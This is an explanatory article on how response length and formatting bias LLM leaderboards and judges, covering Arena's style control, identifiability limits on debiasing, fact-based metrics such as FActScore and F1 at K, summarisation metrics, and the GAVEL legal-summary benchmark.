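P(A wins) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Each β is a model's strength. The z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the estimated effect of one of these differences on the vote. All models share the same γ values, whereas AlpacaEval's length coefficient differs from model to model. The regression estimates the strengths and style effects together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

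For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values and then puts the features on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter more in short answers. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens the ratio is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or about 0.33.

The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win 56% of votes. A model that always had this advantage would gain about 43 Elo points. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be long and the list term absorbed some of the effect of length.

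The changes in rank were uneven. Several models can share a rank because LMSYS treats close scores as ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

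Length had the largest coefficient, but formatting had more effect on the rank of Claude 3 Opus, which rose two places when the regression controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. The shifts were just as large on the subset of hard questions, where the content of an answer should matter more. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to tie for first.

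### How Arena uses style control in 2026

The website is now a company called Arena, and it still corrects for style. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model with extra features to control for style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the code for these rankings, which the company has released. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

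Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the company made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that style control was by then the default for chat. In May 2026 Arena added two terms to the text, vision, search and document rankings. One corrects for voters' tendency to pick the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the earlier part of a conversation came from a model made by the same company.

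On 22 November 2026 the Text Arena leaderboard had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,512 each. The page shows only one ranking and doesn't label it as corrected or uncorrected, so readers can't use it to measure how much style affects the order of the current leaders. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of Arena's data, allows an older comparison, from June 2025. The top two models kept their places under style control, while the four models that shared third place without it ranked 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 7th.

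The scores are now close enough that a modest style effect could reorder them. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026. If the length coefficient from 2024 still applied, a model whose responses were longer by about a sixth of a standard deviation on average would gain seven points, which is the gap between the top two. The coefficient may well have changed, because both the models and the voters have changed since 2024.

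Other companies have adopted the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is plainly a confounder, because a slow server doesn't make an answer worse, but it is harder to say whether length is one.

### What else the correction removes

An invented example shows the difficulty. A model answers 100 questions. It wins 25 of the 50 on which its answers are as long as the baseline's, and 35 of the 50 on which they are longer, so its raw win rate is 60%. A regression on length will attribute the higher win rate of the longer answers to their length and predict a win rate of 50% at equal length.

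If the extra words were padding and the judge liked padding, 50% is the fair score. But if the model knew more about the second group of questions and used the extra words to report what it knew, it deserved its 60%, and the correction removed its advantage in knowledge. The regression gives the same result in both cases because the lengths and verdicts are identical.

Dubois and colleagues aim to measure only a model's effect on the verdict at a fixed length. Their correction therefore removes any real quality that affects the verdict through length. The human verdicts collected by Hu and colleagues suggest that this can happen even with everyday requests, although the human judges may also have been rewarding length itself.

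The prediction for equal length also assumes that a shorter answer from the same model would be the same in every other way. But a model that has to cut its answer by half must choose what to leave out, and models may differ in how well they choose. A regression on unshortened answers provides no information about that skill.

### Quality and bias that no number of comparisons can separate

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a stricter limit for rankings of individual answers. They use a Bradley-Terry model in which each answer i has its own quality θ_i and a fixed feature x_i, such as its length or whether it contains elaboration:

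P(a beats b) = logistic( θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ )

The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards the feature, and κ is its bias towards the answer shown first. If we add δx_i to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c, for any number δ, the changes cancel and every predicted probability stays the same.

For example, suppose that an elaborate answer beats a plain one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 1.0. The answers may be equally good, with a bias of 1.0, or the elaborate answer may be better by 1.0, with no bias, or worse by 0.5, with a bias of 1.5. More comparisons would make the 73% more precise, but they cannot show which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Whatever value they gave to c, the model fitted the verdicts equally well once they had re-estimated the qualities, and using 26 times as many comparisons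 did not change this.

Analysts can still obtain a single value for c by adding a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before they see the data. With the usual prior, the estimate is

c = λN × Cov(φ, x) / (λN × Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is the apparent quality, θ + cx, which the comparisons do determine. N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set the strength of the prior. Because of the covariance in the numerator, if longer answers look better on average, the formula counts that tendency as bias, apart from some shrinkage towards zero. This amounts to assuming that true quality has no correlation with length, which is the point in dispute for professional writing.

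The proof doesn't carry over directly to AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena. It assumes that each answer has its own quality and one fixed length, whereas a model on a leaderboard has one overall strength and writes hundreds of answers of different lengths. This variation in length allows the regression to estimate a length coefficient. If a model's answers always exceeded the baseline's by the same amount, the AlpacaEval length term would be a constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model's strength. Even when lengths vary, the coefficient still combines any reward for padding with any reward for fuller content, as in the example of the 100 questions.

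### Fifteen judges and five good answers

Xu and colleagues also tested the correction on a task where they knew which answers were best. They assembled short overviews of the Moon, each with six statements drawn from a set of 12 true and 12 false ones. An overview's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. About half the overviews also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Each pool contained 30 overviews, five of them fully correct. A judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how many of the five correct overviews appeared in its top five, with and without a correction for elaboration.

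| Judge | Pools | Estimated bias towards elaboration | Share of best five found | Share found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
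| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1–3 each | +0.05 to +0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction helped cheap judges that could recognise a good answer but gave elaboration too much credit. The improvement is statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, since the other three judges with large gains had too few pools. Stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers without the correction. These results show the method at its best, because the correction assumes that elaboration is unrelated to quality, and the researchers had arranged for that to be true.

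Claude Haiku 4.5's recall of the best answers fell from 0.93 to 0.87 after the correction. This judge leaned slightly towards plain answers, so the correction raised the elaborate ones. The three pools contained only 15 best answers, so the drop amounts to one answer. That is weak evidence that the correction can reduce recall, but Xu and colleagues also applied it to a simulated judge with no bias, and recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

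In separate tests on pairs of answers of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer every time. However, it penalised answers padded with obvious filler. A correction based on word count treats elaboration and filler alike, even though they have opposite effects on this judge's choices. Xu and colleagues therefore recorded whether an answer contained elaboration rather than its length.

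### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

On existing collections of answers, the result depended on whether length was a sign of quality. In one subset of LLMBar where the worse answer is deliberately attractive, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. A correction for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, but it was fitted to those same labels, which supplied information that comparisons alone cannot.

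SummEval, a collection of news summaries scored by people, gave the opposite result. Longer summaries tended to score higher, and correcting for length reduced recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chat answers, recall also fell, from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because its reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which favors detailed answers. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings.

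Correcting for length can also go too far in multiple-choice tests. Some of these tests rank the options by the log-probability that a model assigns to each, which puts longer options at a disadvantage because every additional token lowers the total. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the common remedy of dividing by length often creates a bias towards longer options.

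Xu and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether to correct a ranking for length. The tester obtains reliable verdicts on a few pairs, called anchors, from people or a strong judge. The correction is applied only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials for each number of anchors, the test wrongly allowed the correction twice with five anchors and never with ten or more. But it is too cautious, and even with 40 anchors it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was spurious. The test is also biased toward length if the anchor graders are, which matters if clinicians or lawyers also overrate long answers.

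Another solution is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and the verdict depends only on c and the order of presentation. The comparisons can then determine the bias without any prior. *Judging the Judges* used much the same design to measure length bias. A leaderboard's builder could do this with a sample of each model's answers and subtract only the reward for empty elaboration, without removing the credit for additional content. That would take more work than a regression on existing verdicts, because someone has to rewrite the answers and check that the content hasn't changed.

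### The case for correcting anyway

Defenders of the regression can reply that an uncorrected leaderboard also rests on an assumption, that longer answers deserve all the extra credit judges give them. The results with the detailed and concise instructions make that hard to believe. Users think of a leaderboard as comparing models, and Dubois and colleagues argue that its order should not depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. Their correction reduced the variation in scores across the three prompts from 25% to 10% of the average score. Developers also train models to do well on leaderboards, so they can end up targeting length if it is rewarded, even if the reward looks harmless at first.

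The method's developers also acknowledge its limits. Dubois and colleagues note that it assumes one wants to compare models at equal length, and they tested it only on fairly simple English instructions. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and says that it leaves out one factor, the worked explanation of a reasoning problem, which can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly, and it presented the corrected ranking alongside the original.

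This defence is persuasive for everyday chat, where a longer answer is often no more useful. It is weaker for a case summary or a planning brief, where answers fail mainly by leaving things out. The regressions behind both leaderboards include word count but no measure of content. When Hou and colleagues added an estimate of unique content to their analysis of scientists' votes, content had a clear effect and length had no detectable effect. Content is hard to measure in open conversation because nobody has written down what a good answer should include, but experts have done this for many professional tasks.

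## Why do longer summaries and reports score higher when graders count facts?

Graders who tick off items on an experts' list have less room for length bias than those who give an overall mark. But a longer answer can still score higher because it has space for more of the items.

The size of this advantage depends partly on how much an irrelevant sentence lowers the score. *ProfBench* gives every criterion a positive weight, from 1 to 4, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Adding a point of doubtful relevance can therefore raise the score but not lower it. *PRBench* also has negative weights, down to −10, and reserves −1 to −3 for minor faults such as irrelevant tangents. For example, a response might lose points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section has no bearing on the question. But the expert who writes the rubric has to foresee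 the tangent, so a digression about some other section would go unpenalized.

### Two models and four measures

Suppose experts want 20 facts in a summary. Model A writes 400 words containing 10 facts, 8 of which the experts want. Model B writes 800 words containing 20 facts, 12 of which they want.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8/20 = 0.40 | 12/20 = 0.60 | B |
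| Precision | 8/10 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 | A |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | B |
| Wanted facts per 100 words | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |

A lawyer who can't afford to miss anything would choose B, while someone with fifty summaries to read before a meeting might choose A.

F1 penalizes extra text only lightly. If an answer has n facts, T of them wanted, and the experts' list has K facts, then F1 = 2T / (n + K). Adding facts therefore raises F1 whenever the share of wanted facts among the additions is more than half the current F1. Model A's F1 is 0.53, so extra text would raise its score if more than about 27% of the added facts were wanted. Model B has ten more facts than A, of which four are wanted. That 40% is only half of A's precision, but it is enough to give B the higher F1.

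*ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert writing tasks, reports F1 over a checklist, which gives precision some weight. But adding text with no new facts, such as a repeated conclusion, changes neither recall nor F1. Of the four measures, it would lower only the number of wanted facts per 100 words.

### Measures that adjust for length, and how to game them

Density, the number of wanted facts divided by the number of words, is the simplest adjustment but also the easiest to game. A 20-word sentence with one wanted fact has a density of 5 per 100 words, which is higher than either model's. Density is therefore useful only alongside a minimum for recall or length.

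Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measure precision instead. They break an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and check every fact against a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = average over answers of (supported facts / all facts in the answer)

In Min and colleagues' test on biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, scored 71.5%. The average leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model could raise its score by declining often or by stating fewer facts. They also found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model could also score higher by stopping early.

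The FActScore software therefore includes a penalty for short answers. According to its documentation, copied on ecosyste.ms, the software multiplies the score of any answer with fewer than γ facts (10 by default) by e^(1 − γ/n), where n is the number of facts in the answer. An answer with five facts, all correct, scores 0.37 instead of 1. However, the biographies in the study averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model, so a model could drop more than half of its facts, keep its ten highest-confidence facts, and avoid the penalty.

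F1 at K, a measure introduced with Google DeepMind's LongFact questions, gives credit for quantity as well. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a long answer on an open topic, so the measure replaces the list with a target number, K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the formulas. For an answer with S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

- precision = S / (S + N)
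- recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1 at K = the harmonic mean of the two

The choice of K can decide the winner. Suppose the wanted facts in the example above count as supported and the others as unsupported. A then wins by 0.89 to 0.75 at K = 8 but loses by 0.53 to 0.60 at K = 20. The order changes between K = 11 and K = 12.

F1 at K also gives full credit to true but useless facts. Suppose K is 20 and an answer has 20 supported facts and 10 false ones, for a score of 0.80. Adding 30 trivial but true facts raises its precision from 0.67 to 0.83 and its score to 0.91, although the reader has twice as many claims to get through and the same ten errors.

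Another approach is to penalise detail directly. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, use a language model to sort a document's facts into main points and supporting details before any summary is scored. Their Fact Preservation Score is:

(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

One example is a Windows settings page about camera access, with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that included two main facts and one supporting fact scored 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary included three main facts but also two supporting ones, so it scored only 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25.

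The formula penalises useful detail so heavily that a summary that keeps every fact scores zero. Filler doesn't lower the score because it isn't on the list. In a collection of such screenshots, the human summaries scored 0.40, below seven of the eight models, so the formula may be penalising details that people think worth keeping. Fahimi and colleagues advise against using the formula alone for documents such as audit reports and clinical trial protocols, where readers want the detail.

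### Overlap scores rise even for the wrong summary

Long before chat models, many summarisation researchers switched from ROUGE recall to ROUGE F1 because recall favoured long summaries. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length* (2019) showed that ROUGE F1 also varies with length, and proposed dividing a system's score by the score of a random system with the same average length. In its small human test, people preferred short summaries when asked about verbosity but gave longer ones higher marks for overall quality.

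In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 automatic measures on summaries of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They compared summaries only within groups whose source articles and reference summaries were of similar length. They then shuffled the summaries and scored each against the reference for a different article. A shuffled summary has essentially no relevant content, so any remaining advantage for longer ones must come from length.

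The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, a summary gains when it moves up ten percentiles in length.

| Measure | News | News, shuffled | How-to guides | How-to guides, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | +0.72 | +0.46 | +1.43 | +0.86 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | +0.39 | +0.18 | +1.17 | +0.61 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | +1.33 | +0.95 | +1.23 | +0.63 |
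| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | +0.27 | −0.42 | +0.26 | −1.05 |

About 60% of the ROUGE-1 gain remained after shuffling. A longer text contains more common words, and some of them will match any reference. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning, fell as the shuffled summaries grew longer. These results are good evidence that word-overlap scores rise with length alone, although the summaries came from three models that predate today's chat systems.

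Guo and Vosoughi correct for this with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates the probability of each score from other variables. They use it to predict a summary's score twice, from the model that wrote it and the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary. The first prediction, ŝ_g, uses the summary's actual length, and the second, ŝ_r, assumes that the summary is as long as the reference. The adjusted score is:

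s_adj = s − α × s × (ŝ_g − ŝ_r) / ŝ_g

Suppose a summary scores 40, and the network predicts a score of 36 at the summary's actual length and 30 at the reference's length. With α = 1, the adjusted score is 40 − 40 × 6/36 = 33.3. With α = 0.25, it is 38.3.

The researchers then ranked 14 summarisation systems and compared the rankings with people's ratings of coherence on 100 articles. Setting α to 0.25 worked best, raising the rank correlation by an average of 0.1 across the measures. A linear regression and the random-system method from 2019 did worse.

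However, the researchers tuned α on the same human ratings they used to measure the improvement. Coherence is also a poor test of completeness, since a summary can read smoothly and still omit half the facts. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues, who looked for the best summaries in the same collection, got worse results after correcting for length.

The correction can also be gamed by making summaries either longer or shorter. At α = 0.25, a long summary keeps about three quarters of the gain from its length. A summary shorter than the reference usually gets a bonus, which grows with α. Guo and Vosoughi note that readers in law and medicine may accept longer summaries if they are more complete.

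### Longer summaries can be less accurate and still score higher

In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025) had 17 models summarise news, patents, bills, medical papers and other texts at three lengths. They measured factual consistency with SummaC, a program that checks whether the source text supports the summary. GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 3.5 Haiku also rated a sample of the summaries from 1 to 5.

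| Length | Factual consistency (0–1) | ROUGE-1 | Judge's overall rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.486 | 0.241 | 4.28 |
| 100 tokens | 0.290 | 0.250 | 4.47 |
| 150 tokens | 0.281 | 0.249 | 4.51 |

Almost all of the fall in consistency came between 50 and 100 tokens. SummaC's score isn't an error rate, so the table doesn't show that longer summaries had twice as many errors. The judges saw at most the first 4,000 characters of each source, so they couldn't check claims about anything later. This may help explain how a judge could prefer summaries that SummaC scored as less faithful.

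*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found that longer answers were less precise. It tested several explanations and concluded that the main cause was models running out of facts they knew, rather than early mistakes leading to later ones. On a benchmark that measures only recall, a model can keep earning points after its knowledge has become unreliable. The effect may be smaller when a model summarises a document in front of it, because it has less need to rely on memory.

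Some of the extra words in longer summaries are useful. In *VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote one-sentence summaries of spoken BBC news across 24 languages. Human raters ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, Qwen3-Omni second and Gemma 4 12B last. Gemini and Qwen wrote longer summaries than the BBC's own, while Gemma's were usually shorter.

Jeon and colleagues counted the names of people, places, organisations and groups in the English summaries to see what the extra length added. With two of the three prompting methods, Gemini and Qwen included more names than the BBC's summaries did. This suggests that the extra length wasn't just padding, but a count can't show whether the names were correct or needed. With the third method, which gave the models five worked examples first, Gemini included about as many names as the BBC, yet its summaries were more similar to the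 BBC's on average than with the other methods (0.727 compared with about 0.69). With only three models, the study also can't separate the effect of length from that of general ability.

A summary can also be more informative without being longer. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, but raters found them more informative and more faithful, which suggests that the human writers chose better what to include. People ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90% of cases, and model judges did so in 70 to 95%.

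### When every summary gets nearly full marks

Fahimi and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow wanted to choose a summarisation model, but their judge's marks hardly differed between models. On 445 contracts, the average marks of eight models differed by at most 0.002 for absence of invented claims, 0.025 for clarity and 0.057 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. On three public collections of papers, government reports and patents, five models all received overall marks between 9.0 and 9.6 out of 10.

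Completeness was the exception, with a span of 0.182 on the contracts. An average of the four marks would therefore rank models mostly by completeness, the mark that extra text is most likely to raise. Such a ranking may favor longer outputs, but the researchers didn't report how marks varied with length on the contracts.

In their test with a length limit, five models had to summarise groups of related documents in under 100 words, and the judge's average marks fell from above 9 to between 4.2 and 6.8. The judge was comparing each summary with a reference of roughly 450 to 600 words. The researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge often treated omitted details as if the model had invented something.

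One of ServiceNow's own models received the highest marks and broke the limit most often, but it covered only 38.5% of the main facts, the lowest share of the five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 69.3% and received lower marks. The researchers don't claim that breaking the limit caused the high marks, though the highest marks fell by about a point when they replaced the limit with an instruction to write for a service agent. If a judge can give its highest mark to the summary with the fewest main facts, its overall mark can't replace a count of those facts.

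### Length checks in professional benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks for professional work have published checks on length. *PRBench* plots scores in law and finance against the average length of each model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as those of the best-scoring models. Kimi K2 Thinking had about the same finance score as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. The benchmark doesn't adjust scores for length.

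The link is also weak across models in *ProfBench*. The Spearman correlation between average length and score, calculated from the results for its 28 models, is about 0.19, compared with 0.70 in MA-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without its reasoning mode, wrote 24,167 characters on average and scored 46.6%, while o3 wrote 4,158 and scored 61.4%. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest score at 27.6%, wrote only 1,784 characters.

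*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert research reports, found almost no relationship between length and score. Across 800 reports, the Pearson correlation between word count and score was −0.02, and the Spearman correlation was 0.10. Differences between tasks could have hidden a bias, so *DEER* also calculated the correlation within each of its 50 tasks, and the Pearson correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 in 36 of them. With about 16 reports per task, chance alone would put only about 28 tasks in that range, so there is little sign of a hidden length bias. However, a judge rated report quality on a ten-point scale, so this result is only weak evidence about benchmarks that count facts.

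*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but that a model with longer answers did not always have a higher average score. For each of six judges, the median correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520 characters, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230. The paper concludes that judges with a rubric reward coverage, and that length is only correlated with coverage.

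That conclusion is plausible, but equal averages from two models are weak evidence for it. If Sonnet's answers were worse in other ways, their extra length could have raised their scores enough to offset those weaknesses. A stronger test would compare answers of different lengths from the same model.

*ProfBench* did this with GPT-5, which has a setting for how much it writes. The table gives scores in per cent.

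| Setting | Average characters | Overall score | Finding information | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 66.7 |

The first 1,700 or so extra characters added 3.0 points, and the next 1,700 added 1.1. The score for finding information kept rising at nearly the same rate while the reasoning score rose more slowly, as expected if extra length mainly makes room for more facts.

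The three-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, although the paper calls the effect minimal and typically within the standard deviation of the scores, which was between 1.1 and 1.8 points. That standard deviation measures the variation between single runs. Each score is an average of 16 runs, so its random error is only a quarter as large.

GPT-5 would have kept its lead with a score three points lower. Even on the low setting, with shorter answers, it scored slightly higher than o3, the next best model. A three-point change could matter more to the ranking of the models below GPT-5, since o3, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all scored between 58.2% and 61.4%. The test covered only GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether those models would gain or lose as much from a change in length.

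## What did the length and residual-content checks show for legal case summaries?

A checklist score leaves out anything in a summary that is not on the list. Dou and colleagues built GAVEL to score that material too. They also published the length of each model's summaries, so readers can check, for the same ranking, both how much of the text lies outside the checklist and whether models that write more also score higher.

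The test has 100 cases from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website that holds court documents and summaries by legal experts. An expert needs one to four hours to write a summary. There are 20 cases at each of five sizes, from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens of documents. Of the 100 cases, 83 date from 2025, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training. Six of the twelve models are proprietary, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other six are open models that anyone can download and run.

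Every model received the documents, the definitions of the 26 checklist items used for grading, and a request for a narrative in paragraphs "without being excessively long or overly detailed". There was no word limit, so the lengths show how each model responded to a request to be brief.

### How GAVEL scores a summary

The 26 items come from *ExpertLongBench*, whose developers spent about 11 hours drawing them up with legal researchers. Some items, such as the terms of a settlement, apply only to certain cases. For each item, a model judge extracts the values from the model's summary and the expert's, along with the exact words that support them. About three quarters of the items have more than one value, because a case may have several plaintiffs or a dozen rulings.

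The judge then compares the two sets. If an item has a single value, the model gets 1 if both versions give the same information, 0.5 if one contains the other, and 0 if they differ. For lists, the judge matches the entries one by one. GAVEL pools the values from all the items and calculates precision, recall and F1, so an item with ten values counts for more than an item with one, and unneeded detail lowers the score. For example, a model that gives the filing date as 30 April 2025 would get half credit if the expert wrote April 2025, the same as if it had been vaguer than the expert.

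GAVEL also compares residual facts, which are the facts in a summary that no checklist item covers. It removes all the text that the judge has tied to a checklist item, and a language model lists the separate facts in what is left, skipping filler and counting a repeated fact once. "The case is closed" is a typical residual fact, since no checklist item covers the status of the case. The judge matches the residual facts in the model's summary against those in the expert's, which gives a second F1 score. Residual facts appeared in 78% of the expert summaries, with an average of 6.8.

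Finally, the judge rates how closely the summary resembles the expert's in five aspects of style: reading level, order of events, sentence structure, layout and citations. The three parts combine as follows:

score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist F1 + r × residual F1] + 0.1 × style

The weight r, or residual ratio, is the share of the expert summary's text that is residual content. It averages about 11%, so the checklist has roughly 80% of the weight in the score, and residual facts and style have about 10% each. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 59.1 for the checklist, 7.3 for residual facts and 71.0 for style. With r at 0.11, these averages give 0.9 × (0.89 × 59.1 + 0.11 × 7.3) + 0.1 × 71.0 = 55.2. The published score differs slightly, at 55.4, because GAVEL applies the formula to each case with that case's own r.

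The residual ratio can also be calculated for a model's own summary, to describe how far it strayed from the checklist. Suppose an expert's summary has 500 words, 50 of them residual, and a model's has 900 words, 180 of them residual. The model's ratio is 20%, but the formula still uses the expert's 10%, so a model can't make its residual facts count for more by writing more of them. If the expert's summary had no residual text, r would be zero, and the model could add any amount of off-list material without changing this part of its score.

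In GAVEL, the residual is a piece of text. Neither ratio involves a regression residual, which is the gap between an actual score and a predicted one. For example, if a regression on length predicts 53 points for a model that scores 55, the regression residual is 2 points.

### The two models with the most text outside the checklist

The prose of the current paper still gives 51.0 for the best proprietary model and 45.9 for the best open one, which are left over from its first version. The current results are these:

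| Model | Overall | Checklist F1 | Residual F1 | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4 | 59.1 | 7.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 56.9 | 9.4 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 8.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 10.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 17.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 49.5 | 52.8 | 5.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.8 | 51.8 | 6.3 | 66.2 |
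| Qwen3 14B | 47.6 | 50.4 | 4.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 45.8 | 49.0 | 1.8 | 62.2 |
| Gemma3 12B | 43.7 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 59.9 |
| Gemma3 27B | 42.9 | 45.8 | 3.5 | 59.9 |

GPT-5 wrote the longest summaries, at 943 words on average, but came sixth. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 476 words, so writing more was not enough to reach the top of this ranking.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were also the only models that devoted a larger share of their summaries to material outside the checklist than the experts did. Their residual ratios were 18.4% and 18.6%, compared with 11.1% for the human summaries. They had by far the best residual scores, but these added little to their overall scores. GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten points on residual facts, which raised its overall score by about one point, but trailed it by 5.3 points on the checklist, which lowered its overall score by about four.

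Most of GPT-5's extra words covered matters on the checklist. About 175 of its 943 words (18.6%) were off-list. GPT-5 wrote 467 more words than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even if Gemini had written nothing off-list, such material would account for less than 40% of the difference. Despite the extra words, GPT-5 matched the experts less closely, with a checklist F1 4.4 points lower than Gemini's.

Dou and colleagues print one case in full that shows what the extra words in a longer summary can contain. A Palestinian woman in immigration detention in Texas asked a federal court to release her. The expert's summary has 496 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's has 498 and GPT-5's has 944. GPT-5's summary repeats, under a separate heading, that an immigration judge granted bond and that the government's appeal blocked her release. It ends by noting that there has been no trial, appeal, settlement or monitoring, although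 the prompt specified that such items should be included only where they applied. But it also has more detail about the conditions of her detention, which a lawyer on the case might want.

The repeated passage is padding, but neither check is certain to detect it. Repetition doesn't change F1, and it doesn't raise the residual ratio if the judge matches both passages to the same checklist item. A summary with a low residual ratio therefore kept to the listed subjects but may still repeat itself.

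A high ratio is just as ambiguous. More than 90% of the summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 contained over eight residual facts, while the other models averaged fewer than four. If a summary has eight residual facts and the expert's has seven, an F1 of 17% corresponds to about 1.3 shared facts. So the two models mostly chose different residual facts than the experts did. Some of those facts may still have been useful to readers, but GAVEL doesn't measure this because it checks residual facts only against the expert's summary.

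### One positive correlation from two unlike groups

Across all the individual summaries, the Pearson correlation between length and score, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was 0.31. Length could therefore account for about 10% of the variation in scores (0.31 squared).

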